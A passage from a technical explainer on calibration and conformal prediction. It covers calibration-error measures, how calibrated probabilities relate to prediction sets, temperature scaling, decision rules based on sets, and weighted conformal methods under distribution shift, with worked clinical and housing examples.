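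The cutoff error is testable. With probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate from n cases is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value, whatever the distribution. This bound is loose for ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.1, it is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1.2 million cases. Isotonic regression, which recalibrates scores by fitting a step function that never decreases, has a similar bound on its cutoff error. Ordinary Platt scaling has no such bound, but Rossellini and colleagues describe a modified version that does have one.

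The cutoff error is only partly actionable. Adjusting the scores without changing their order could lower the doctor's average loss by at most twice the cutoff error. Rossellini and colleagues consider this a fair standard, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. But the standard excludes some useful adjustments. If the fourth decimal of the score determines who has the disease, the cutoff error is close to zero, even though a doctor who noticed the pattern could diagnose every patient correctly.

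Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object to this restriction and instead change how the decision maker uses the scores. They prove that no measure can be both testable and fully actionable for someone who acts on the exact scores. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), is for people who first round the scores to a grid of values 1/m apart, where m is a power of two that roughly balances the rounding error 1/m against the miscalibration of the rounded scores. If SCDL is at most 0.01 and outcomes are valued from 0 to 1, a user who rounds to this grid loses at most 0.04 on average compared with the best possible reassignment of their actions. In their experiments, when the best adjustment changed the order of the scores, SCDL still tracked the losses from bad decisions but the cutoff error did not.

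The table compares these measures and a binned ECE that Bairaktari and colleagues analyse for people who round their scores. The last column shows roughly how much more data a user needs to halve the theoretical estimation error.

| Measure | If it is small, decisions are nearly as good as with | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Any adjustment of the scores | No amount is enough for every distribution |
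| Distance from calibration | No guarantee | 4 times as much |
| Cutoff calibration error | Any adjustment that keeps the scores in order | 4 times as much |
| Binned ECE, with rounded scores | Any adjustment of the rounded scores | 8 times as much |
| SCDL, with rounded scores | Any adjustment of the rounded scores | Slightly more than 4 times as much |

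## Can one guarantee be turned into the other, and which should a decision rest on?

A user can turn fully calibrated probabilities into prediction sets with guaranteed coverage by including the most probable answers until their probabilities add up to the target coverage. The reverse isn't possible, because marginal coverage doesn't constrain the score of any particular answer.

### From calibrated probabilities to prediction sets

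Suppose a classifier gives each case a list of probabilities q = (q₁, …, q_K), one for each of K labels. The classifier is fully calibrated if, among all cases with the same list q, each label k is correct in a fraction qₖ of them. We can build a prediction set S(q) by adding labels, from most to least likely, until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − α.

Cases with the same list also get the same set, so

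P(Y ∈ S(q) | the list is q) = the sum of qₖ over the labels in S(q) ≥ 1 − α.

Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for every list of probabilities, and so also on average. If a patient's calibrated probabilities are 0.60 for Parkinson's disease, 0.30 for atypical parkinsonism and 0.10 for neither, the 90% set contains the two diseases. Of all patients with those three probabilities, 90% have one of those two diseases.

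Coverage does not require full calibration. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues, 2025) defines a weaker condition, cumulative mass calibration. At a given α, it requires only that the sets S(q) contain the true label at least 1 − α of the time. This is the definition of marginal coverage, so no weaker condition could guarantee coverage.

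Confidence calibration, the most common form of calibration for classifiers, requires only that the top label is right as often as its probability indicates, so it doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose a classifier gives its three labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in every case. The top label is right 60% of the time, the second is never right and the third is right 40% of the time. The classifier meets the requirement, but its 90% sets, which contain the top two labels, include the truth only 60% of the time.

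The proof also assumes perfect calibration, which no finite amount of data can provide. With a known bound on the calibration error, a safety margin can make up for it. In the earlier example of histogram binning, every yes-or-no score was within 0.07 of the true frequency, with probability at least 90% over the draw of the held-out data. For 90% coverage, the user can give a single answer only when its score is at least 0.97, and list both answers otherwise. Coverage is then at least 90% in every bin, provided the 0.07 bound holds.

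### Why coverage does not calibrate a score

Suppose a classifier ranks three diagnoses for each patient and always gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, but the first is right for 60% of patients, the second for 31% and the third for 9%. In split conformal prediction, the error (1 minus the probability of the correct diagnosis) is then 0.02 for 60% of the held-out patients, 0.985 for 31% and 0.995 for 9%. With many held-out patients and a 90% target, the error threshold is 0.985, so every prediction set contains the top two diagnoses. Coverage is 91%, which meets the target, but the top diagnosis, given a probability of 0.98, is right only 60% of the time.

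If prediction sets have 90% coverage overall, a set with a single label doesn't make that label 90% certain. When half of the sets contain every label and the other half contain only one, the single labels may be right only 80% of the time, because the full sets always include the correct label and raise the average to 90%.

Coverage for each individual case would be enough to recover the probabilities. Kazantsev and colleagues imagine prediction sets that have exactly the right coverage for each case at every level of α. If a patient's set drops a diagnosis as soon as the required coverage falls to 90%, that diagnosis has a probability of 10%. But no method can produce informative sets with this property without making assumptions about the data.

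### Does temperature scaling make the sets larger?

A user who wants both guarantees might recalibrate the classifier first and then apply split conformal prediction to the new probabilities. The prediction sets keep their coverage if the two steps use separate held-out data. Their size can change a lot, depending on how the method defines an error.

Dabah and Tirer (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. All their classifiers were overconfident, so temperature scaling divided the raw outputs by a number T above 1, which made the probabilities more even. They compared a simple definition of error, 1 minus the probability of the correct label, with an adaptive one, which adds up the probabilities from the most probable label down to the correct one. The adaptive definition aims to make coverage more equal between easy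 and hard images. The table shows the average number of labels per set at 90% coverage.

| Images and network | Simple error, before and after | Adaptive error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet152 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.34, 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ResNet50 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.31, 9.14 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), ResNet50 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.04, 1.13 |

Temperature scaling barely changed the sets based on the simple error, and for a yes-or-no question it can't change them at all, because it keeps all the scores in the same order. But it made the adaptive sets much larger on the two harder data sets. Dividing by T lowers the running totals of probability for an image, and also the threshold those totals have to reach. The threshold depends mostly on hard images, whose probabilities were already fairly even, so it tends to fall less than the totals for a typical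 image, which then needs more labels to reach it.

The one advantage of the larger sets was that coverage moved closer to 90% in the classes where it was worst. In the worst-covered 5% of CIFAR-100 classes, the adaptive sets' average distance from 90% fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. Dabah and Tirer therefore suggest using two temperatures, one for the confidence scores that users see and another to balance the size of the sets against coverage in each class.

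Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same pattern with six calibration methods on CIFAR-100. All six reduced the expected calibration error, from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, but enlarged the adaptive sets, from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. Lowering the temperature had the opposite effect. For one network on ImageNet, lowering it from 1.3 to 0.5 reduced the average set from 20 labels to 5. Very low temperatures made the sets grow again because the computer rounded small probabilities to zero.

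*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) concludes that the effect of temperature scaling on set size depends on whether it makes the probabilities more even or more extreme. Recalibrating an underconfident classifier makes its probabilities more extreme, which should shrink adaptive sets.

### Self-calibrating conformal prediction

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) combines the two guarantees for numerical outcomes. It aims for a calibrated prediction and an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α among cases with the same prediction. If the predictions are calibrated, houses with a predicted price of $400,000 sell for $400,000 on average, but this alone doesn't show how widely prices vary around that average.

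The method starts from a fitted model and a held-out set. It recalibrates the predictions with isotonic regression, which fits a step function in which each step's height is the average outcome of the cases on it.

1. Pick a candidate outcome y and add the new case to the held-out set with y as its outcome.
2. Run isotonic regression on the enlarged set. The height of the new case's step is its recalibrated prediction.
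3. Compute the absolute errors of all the cases on that step, including the new one.
4. Keep y if the new case's error is no larger than the 1 − α quantile of these errors.
5. Repeat for every candidate, or in practice for a fine grid of them. The values kept form the prediction set.

Repeating the first two steps for every candidate is called Venn-Abers calibration. Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej proposed it in 2012 for yes-or-no outcomes, and van der Laan and Alaa extended it to numerical outcomes.

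When y is the true outcome, the regression treats all the cases alike, so by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of the cases on its step. Both guarantees follow from this. The new case's expected outcome is the average outcome on the step, which is the prediction. Its error is equally likely to have any rank among the errors on the step, so the usual rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α there.

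This doesn't contradict the result that calibration can't be guaranteed for continuous scores, because the steps group cases. With n held-out cases, a step typically contains on the order of n^(2/3) of them, so 1,000 cases would give roughly ten steps of 100.

But nobody knows which candidate is the true outcome. The user sees a range of recalibrated predictions, and the theorem guarantees only that the one for the true outcome is perfectly calibrated. The range shrinks quickly as the held-out set grows. To report a single number, van der Laan and Alaa take the midpoint and move it towards the overall average, moving it further when the range is wider. For a yes-or-no outcome with a range from 0.6 to 0.7 and an overall frequency of 0.3, the midpoint of 0.65 moves a tenth of the way to 0.3, which gives 0.615.

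One test of self-calibrating intervals used survey data from 15,656 people to predict how much each person used medical services. In one setting the model was deliberately chosen to overestimate use, and in the other it was fairly well calibrated. Self-calibrating intervals were the narrowest of the methods compared in both settings, and they reached the 90% target coverage among both white and non-white people. Ordinary split conformal intervals covered one group too often and the other too rarely. Intervals computed separately in five or ten fixed bins of predictions tended to have coverage below the target.

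The method doesn't guarantee coverage by race. It worked here because outcomes varied more among people with higher predicted use, so adapting the intervals to the prediction also adapted them to most differences between people. In simulations, the intervals' advantage in width grew as the original model became less calibrated, and appeared with as few as 50 held-out cases. Unlike the jackknife+, the method needs data that the model has not been fitted to.

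### Using prediction sets to adjust probabilities

Kazantsev and colleagues work in the other direction, using conformal sets to correct a classifier's probabilities. For each case, they compute the conformal set, then choose a temperature for that case alone so that the new probabilities of the labels in the set add up to 1 − α.

In the example with probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the conformal set contains the top two diagnoses, which have a total probability of 0.995. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers this total to 0.90 and changes the three probabilities to about 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. These are much closer to the true frequencies of 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09, but the top diagnosis's probability is still too high because the coverage guarantee fixes the total for one set and doesn't determine how to divide it among the labels.

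On image classification tasks, especially those with many classes, the method also reduced standard measures of calibration error, such as the expected calibration error. These improvements are empirical, because the guarantee applies only at the chosen α.

### Maximising the average, or securing a floor

Which guarantee is more useful for a decision depends on the goal. Let the utility u(a, y) measure how good the result is when the action is a and the outcome is y. If a classifier is fully calibrated, then among cases where it predicts the list of probabilities q, an action's average utility equals its expected utility computed from q. So someone who has only the forecast and wants the highest average utility can't do better than to pick the action with the highest expected utility.

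Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study someone who instead wants the result to reach some minimum utility with high probability. The table shows two of the four actions and two of the four conditions from one of their experiments, on chest X-rays.

| True condition | Utility of no action | Utility of more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 4 |
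| COVID-19 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of being normal and a 20% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and testing has 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, so a doctor who maximises expected utility does nothing.

A doctor who wants a minimum result that holds with 90% probability needs a prediction set that includes both conditions. Within that set, the worst result is 0 for doing nothing and 4 for testing. The max-min rule picks the action with the best worst result, so the doctor orders tests.

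The floor holds because the utility can fall below it only when the set misses the true condition, which happens with probability at most α. Marginal coverage is enough for this, though the floor then holds on average over patients, not for each one. The same reasoning applies to the jackknife+, but its guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2α. If a 90% jackknife+ interval for a house price starts at $350,000, a lender who lends that amount is guaranteed only that loans set this way will be at or below the sale price at least 80% of the time.

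Kiyani and colleagues prove that if α is below 1/2 and the decision maker knows nothing except the sets and their coverage, the max-min rule gives the best guarantee against the least favourable distribution. They also prove that relying on sets need not lose anything. Take any policy that chooses action a(x) for a case with features x and promises a floor ν(x), where

P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

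Let C(x) contain every outcome y for which u(a(x), y) is at least ν(x). This set contains the true outcome exactly when the policy's action a(x) yields a utility of at least ν(x), so its coverage is at least 1 − α. Because a(x) yields at least ν(x) for every outcome in the set, the action chosen by the max-min rule has a worst-case utility over the set of at least ν(x) too. The best possible policy is therefore a max-min rule applied to some family of sets with valid coverage.

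Those sets have to suit the utilities, because ordinary conformal sets give a valid floor that is often lower than necessary. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses the classifier's probabilities to estimate which outcomes are worth covering in each case, then uses held-out data to ensure coverage.

So probabilities can still be useful to a cautious person, even given the theorem. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a version of the argument for a single case with known probabilities, from which the doctor could compute the floor directly. Conformal sets are valuable because their floor holds even when the probabilities are wrong.

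In the X-ray experiment, the policy that maximised expected utility from calibrated probabilities had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations with α = 0.05, it recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%.

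These comparisons depend on the chosen utilities. If missing COVID-19 is much worse than the table implies, a doctor who maximises expected utility would order more tests too. The floor also ignores how bad outcomes outside the prediction set are. For example, if the chance of COVID-19 is 5% and the utility of missing it is −200, expected utility is −0.5 for doing nothing and 4.2 for testing, so a doctor who maximises expected utility orders tests. But a 90% set can contain "normal" alone, in which case a doctor following the max-min rule does nothing. Someone who fears rare disasters therefore needs a very small α or good probabilities.

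### A floor for each action

A floor that holds on average over patients can still fail for a particular treatment. Suppose 10% of patients have surgery and half of them end up below the promised floor, while only 5% of the others do. Overall, 9.5% of patients fall below it, which satisfies a 10% limit. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the floor to hold separately for each action:

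P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a ) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

This brings the guarantee closer to calibration, which holds separately at each score. The guarantee is harder to achieve than coverage in fixed groups, because changing the prediction sets changes which patients have surgery. The algorithm uses held-out data to choose a separate threshold for each action. On two real data sets, its coverage for each action was much closer to the target than that of earlier conformal methods, and its utility was competitive.

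The theory is weaker for guarantees on each action than for the overall floor. Sets with the right coverage for each action still produce a policy that meets its guarantees, but a better policy may exist that no such sets can produce. For example, a specialised treatment may be excellent for a few easy cases and poor for the rest. A policy not based on sets could use it only for the easy cases, while the set-based policy may have to use a safe default for some of them.

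### People who decide with sets

Human decision makers may not follow the max-min rule. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no single correct way to use a prediction set to get the best average result, because the set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. Suppose three doctors initially give diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then see the 95% set {B, C}. One might treat B and C as equally likely. Another might keep B twice as likely as C and leave 5% for A. The third, who knows how often each diagnosis was right when this set appeared, could reach a different answer from both.

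Hullman and colleagues also warn that users misread marginal coverage as a statement about the individual patient, and that some applied papers make the same mistake. Another of their objections also applies to probabilities. A doctor who has examined the patient may know things the model doesn't, so a score calibrated on the model's information can lead to a worse decision than the doctor's own judgment.

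Sets do suit some tasks. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using them to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A short list can also save effort when there are hundreds of possible labels. In earlier experiments, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set.

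*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested whether the varying size of conformal sets helps people, beyond the benefit of seeing several options. Participants did a difficult task with no help, with a fixed number of likely labels, or with conformal sets that had the same coverage as the fixed lists. The conformal sets gave an advantage, but Hullman and colleagues describe the effects in this and similar experiments as relatively small. In one image-labelling study, the sets helped most on images unlike the training data, and even there accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher than with a list of the top labels and their scores. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so these experiments can't show whether sets help people avoid the rare, serious mistakes that the max-min rule was designed for.

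## What is left of both guarantees when new data differ from old?

Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. But a hospital may use a model that another hospital trained, or an estate agent may price today's houses from last year's sales. Coverage and calibration can then both fail, and the user may not notice until the outcomes are known.

### Where the proofs break

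Only one of the three steps in the jackknife+ coverage proof needs exchangeable data. That step shows that the new case is no more likely than any other point to be "strange", or unusually hard to predict. If house prices have jumped since the last recorded sale, every new house may be strange.

Both guarantees can fail when the mix of patients changes, even if outcomes depend on the features exactly as before. The clinic's intervals covered all the younger patients but only 80% of the older ones, which gave 90% coverage because the two groups were equally large. If 90% of its new patients are older, coverage falls to 82%. Suppose also that equal numbers of younger and older patients received a score of 0.5, and that 20% of those younger patients and 80% of those older patients had the disease. The score was calibrated because half of the patients who received it had the disease. If 90% of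 the new patients with that score are older, 74% of all new patients with that score have the disease.

A score equal to each patient's true probability, given all the features, would stay calibrated after such a change, and intervals with the right coverage for every individual case would keep their coverage. But no method can guarantee such scores or intervals without assumptions about the data.

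### A kidney-disease model in a second hospital

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested both properties on patients from two countries. The study trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease. The first cohort was 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, with 279 used for training, 60 for recalibration and split conformal prediction, and 61 for testing. The second was 97 patients from a Boston hospital, only 23 of whom had the disease. The table gives the range across the five classifiers.

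| Measure | 61 Indian test patients | 97 Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of sets with a 90% target | 80.3% to 98.4% | 20.6% to 24.7% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.000 to 0.022 | 0.680 to 0.761 |
| Chance of scoring a random sick patient above a random healthy one | 100% | 48% to 58% |

With 97 patients, the standard error of the coverage is only about four percentage points, so the small cohort doesn't explain such a large drop. All of logistic regression's Boston sets contained a single answer, and their coverage was 23.7%, exactly the share of patients with the disease. Its calibration error was 0.761. These results suggest that the model gave nearly every patient a score near 1, which would produce almost the same figures.

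The disease was much rarer in Boston (23.7% of patients, compared with 62.5% in India), but this alone can't explain the failure. The random forest's sets missed 2 of the 61 Indian test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy ones, coverage would have been 91% for healthy patients and 100% for sick ones. With Boston's mix of patients, that averages about 93%.

The Boston data also lacked seven of the 24 features, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. The study defined the disease in Boston by a cutoff on estimated kidney function, whereas the Indian data came with diagnoses. Eniolade describes the comparison as a stress test rather than a formal validation, because the Boston data are a small public sample meant for workshops and software development. The study therefore shows how badly both guarantees can fail, but it doesn't estimate how much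 coverage a typical hospital would lose. It didn't test the jackknife+, which relies on the same assumption of exchangeable data.

### Weighting by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the distribution of outcomes for given features stays the same. If the user knows how the mix has changed, weights can restore the guarantee. The weight w(x) is the density of the features x among new cases divided by their density among old ones. If older patients go from 50% to 90% of cases, w is 1.8 for them and 0.2 for younger patients.

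Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced such weights for split and full conformal prediction in 2019. Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022), in *JAWS*, extended them to the jackknife+. For a new case with features x, training point i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new case's own weight is w(x) divided by the same sum. The models and residuals stay the same. To find the upper limit, the user sorts the upper ends and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest end, until the total reaches 1 − α. For the lower limit, the user starts from the largest lower end and works down. If every ratio is 1, the result is the ordinary jackknife+ interval.

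If the training data include 100 younger and 100 older patients and the new patient is older, each older training patient has a weight of 0.89% and each younger one has a weight of 0.10%. An error on an older patient therefore counts nine times as much as an error on a younger one.

The weighted interval has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, by a weighted version of the tournament proof. A point is now strange if the opponents it beats have a total weight of at least 1 − α, and by the same counting argument, the strange points' weights add up to at most 2α. If we saw all n + 1 points without knowing which one was new, the probability that a given point was the new one would be exactly its weight, which is higher for points typical of the new population. The new case is therefore strange with probability at most 2α. Prinster and colleagues instead argue that every training point is as likely to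 be strange as the new case. That can be false after a shift, but the bound holds without it.

The guarantee requires that any features seen in new cases were also possible among the old ones. If a new case's features were possible but rare, its interval can become infinite. The ratios average 1 over the old population, so with 200 training points they add up to about 200. A new case with a ratio of 50 then has a weight of about 20%, which leaves about 80% for the training points, too little for a finite 90% interval.

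### How well the weights work

Prinster and colleagues tested the weighted jackknife+ on five data sets, including aircraft-wing noise, wine quality and crime rates, with random forests and neural networks. They trained on 200 points and chose the test points so that certain features were more common than in the training data. The weighted version's average coverage was above the 90% target in all ten settings, and significantly higher than the ordinary jackknife+'s in most. On data about wave-energy converters, the ordinary version kept its coverage however strong the shift. Prinster and colleagues suggest that coverage falls mainly when a shift makes hard cases more common.

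Weighted split conformal prediction had similar average coverage and width to the weighted jackknife+, but its coverage varied more between repetitions. For neural networks on the wave-energy data, the standard deviation of coverage was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the weighted jackknife+. On the crime data, the two standard deviations were almost equal.

Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data, which is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the 200 patients in the example, this is about 122. Prinster and colleagues set their shifts so that 200 training points had an effective sample size of about 50, and attributed most of the extra variation in coverage to this reduction.

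Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, studied what this means for a user with one training set. If no ratio exceeds B, their upper limit on the excess miss rate of weighted split conformal prediction grows roughly in proportion to B/√m for large B, where m is the number of held-out points. If B doubles, keeping the same limit therefore takes about four times as much held-out data. They prove a similar limit for the weighted jackknife+, with n in place of m, but only for a very stable algorithm.

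### When the model chooses the new cases

A protein engineer may train a model on measured proteins and then make the new proteins it rates highest. The mix of new proteins then depends on the training data, so the weights above no longer guarantee coverage. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution (2024)* warns that this feedback can build up when a system repeatedly selects its own next data point.

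*JAWS-X* (Prinster, Saria and Liu, 2023) restores the 1 − 2α guarantee for one round of selection. Let w₋ⱼ be the density ratio that the engineer's selection rule would have produced without training point j. The weight of point j is proportional to w₋ⱼ(x) · w₋ⱼ(Xⱼ), and the new case's weight is proportional to w(x)². The engineer knows the selection rule, so they can calculate these ratios.

With 200 measured proteins, this takes 200 model fits. The corresponding version of full conformal prediction would take about 20 million fits for 1,000 new proteins and 100 candidate outcomes. Prinster and colleagues also prove that the guarantee still holds if the user fits only some of the leave-one-out models, though the intervals are often wider or more variable. A weighted form of CV+ has a slightly weaker guarantee.

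### Fixed weights for slow drift

House prices can change even for identical houses, and density ratios for the features can't correct for that. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the user choose weights in advance, giving more weight to cases that probably resemble the new one. For data in time order, the weights could be wᵢ = 0.99ⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ, so that each sale counts 1% less than the next. All weights must lie between 0 and 1, and the new case has weight 1. Dividing each weight by the total, including the new case's weight, gives normalised weights vᵢ, which are then used to calculate the interval as before.

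Its coverage is at least

1 − 2α − (v₁d₁ + … + vₙdₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data's distributions before and after training point i is swapped with the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The proof works by swapping the new case with a point chosen at random, with probabilities equal to the normalised weights. Without the swap, the chosen point would be strange with probability at most 2α, and swapping point i can raise its chance of being strange by at most dᵢ.

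If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose this distance grows by at most 0.0001 per sale. With 1,000 past sales, the ordinary jackknife+ could lose up to 10 percentage points of guaranteed coverage, but the weights above limit the loss to 2 points. After one sudden change k sales ago, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is about 13 points for 200 sales and less than 1 point for 500.

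Weights that decay faster would reduce the old market's influence sooner but leave too little data. If each sale has 10% less weight than the next, the new case's normalised weight is just over 10%, so a 90% interval is infinite.

Barber and colleagues tested the idea mainly with full conformal prediction and least squares, aiming for 90% coverage. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, and changes in the Democratic vote in 1,957 US counties from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone. For the vote predictions, they gave more weight to counties that had similar populations in 2016.

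| Method | Electricity coverage | Electricity width | Election coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 74.3% |
| Weighted interval | 89.0% | 0.606 | 82.0% |
| Weighted interval and weighted model | 89.3% | 0.527 | 84.0% |

Weighting the model as well gave narrower intervals for electricity because the predictions adapted to recent data. Such a model isn't symmetric, so the method must randomly swap the time labels of two cases before fitting. On the election data, coverage remained well below 90% even with weights.

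Time series are harder still, because neighbouring outcomes often depend on each other. The bound above still holds, since it doesn't require independence, but the dᵢ may be large or unknown. If they are computed from the residuals instead of the raw data, they can be small even when the data are strongly dependent, for instance when a linear model captures the pattern and leaves independent noise. A model that relies heavily on the latest outcome may predict badly after the random swap. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès instead adjust α as outcomes arrive, lowering it after too many misses and raising it after too few. This controls the long-run share of misses, not the probability of a miss for the next case.

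### Weighted frequencies for calibrated scores

Density ratios can also repair histogram binning, which gives each case the observed frequency in its bin. Gupta and colleagues replace this frequency with a weighted one:

the sum of w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ over the bin, divided by the sum of w(Xᵢ) over the bin.

Suppose a bin holds 100 younger patients, 20 with the disease, and 100 older patients, 80 with the disease. The unweighted frequency of disease is 0.5. Weighting younger patients by 0.2 and older patients by 1.8 gives (0.2 × 20 + 1.8 × 80)/200 = 0.74, the correct frequency for the new mix of patients.

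If every ratio lies between two known positive numbers L and U, then with probability at least 1 − α all B bins have an error of at most

c · (U/L)² · √( B ln(6B/α) / (2n) ),

provided n is large enough. The constant c doesn't depend on the data. In the example, U/L is 9, so the limit is 81 times as high as without a shift, and offsetting that would take 6,561 times as much data. This limit is probably far too pessimistic for most data, but it shows how strongly the guarantee depends on the size of the shift. The weighted jackknife+ doesn't need bounds on the ratio, because its intervals simply grow when the ratio is extreme.

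### When the user has to estimate the ratio

Users rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it from the features of new cases before any outcomes arrive. For example, they can train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. If it gives a case with features x a probability p̂(x) of being new, then p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) estimates the ratio up to a constant, which cancels out of the weights. In the tests by Prinster and colleagues, coverage with estimated ratios was almost the same as with the true ones.

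The guarantee is weaker when the ratio is estimated. If the estimate comes from separate data, coverage is at least 1 − 2α for the population that the estimated ratio implies. For the real new population, this minimum falls by the total variation distance between the two populations. For example, if a user estimates that 80% of new patients are older but the true share is 90%, guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 drops from 80% to 70%. A wrong estimate can reduce coverage even when there was no shift.

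Gupta and colleagues prove that weighted binning still calibrates scores in the limit of large samples if the estimated ratio converges to the true one everywhere. That convergence also requires assumptions about the data.

| Method | What may change | What the user must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife+ with density ratios | The mix of features | The ratio | Coverage of 1 − 2α |
| *JAWS-X* | The mix of features, in response to the training data | The ratio with and without each training point | Coverage of 1 − 2α |
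| Jackknife+ with fixed weights | Anything | A limit on the drift, to know the loss | Coverage of 1 − 2α minus the loss |
| Weighted binning | The mix of features | The ratio and its bounds | A limited error in every bin |

None of these methods would have given the kidney-disease models a useful guarantee. Density ratios work only if the disease is equally common among Indian and Boston patients with the same recorded features, which is implausible when seven of those features are filled in. Fixed weights would allow for a difference between the two groups, but the possible loss of coverage would be so large that the guarantee would be meaningless.

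The user can't tell from the features alone whether their relationship to the outcome has changed, and so needs some new outcomes. Those outcomes can also serve as a new held-out set. Split conformal prediction that used the 97 Boston patients this way would guarantee 90% coverage for further patients from the same population, however bad the model. But if the scores carry no information about the disease in that population, at least 58% of the prediction sets would have to contain both answers.

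## Can prediction sets replace the confidence scores of classifiers and language models?

The jackknife+ adds residuals to predictions and sorts the results, so it works only when the outcome is a number, not a category such as a diagnosis. Cross-conformal prediction, a close relative, tests each candidate outcome separately by comparing errors, which can also be computed for labels. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) used this form in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* to extend the jackknife+ and CV+ to classification.

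### The jackknife+ for labels

1. For each training point i, fit a classifier to all the other points.
2. Compute its error on point i, for instance 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. For a new case, compute the same classifier's error for every possible label.
4. A label wins a comparison if its error on the new case is larger than the classifier's error on point i. Keep every label that wins fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) comparisons.

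Suppose a clinic has nine patients with known diagnoses and a new patient who may have Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism or neither. With α = 0.2, a diagnosis stays in the prediction set if it wins fewer than eight of its nine comparisons.

| Patient left out | Error on that patient | New patient: Parkinson's | New patient: atypical | New patient: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
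| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Comparisons won | | 5 | 7 | 9 |

"Neither" has the larger error in all nine comparisons, so the method drops it. Atypical parkinsonism stays because the classifiers made even larger errors on patients 8 and 9. The prediction set therefore contains the two diseases.

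The tournament proof uses only the results of comparisons, so the guarantee of 1 − 2α still holds. Romano and colleagues also give a version of jackknife-minmax for labels, which guarantees 1 − α. In every comparison for a label, it uses that label's smallest error across all the classifiers. Here those errors are 0.34, 0.69 and 0.89, which again win 5, 7 and 9 comparisons, so the prediction set is the same.

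Unlike a jackknife+ interval, a set of labels can be empty. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify. But empty sets can also appear because the classifier is more accurate than the coverage target requires. Suppose split conformal prediction gives exactly 90% coverage with a classifier whose top label is right 98% of the time. At least 8% of the sets must then leave out a correct top label, and these sets are empty because any set that contains a label includes the top one.

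### Choosing the error

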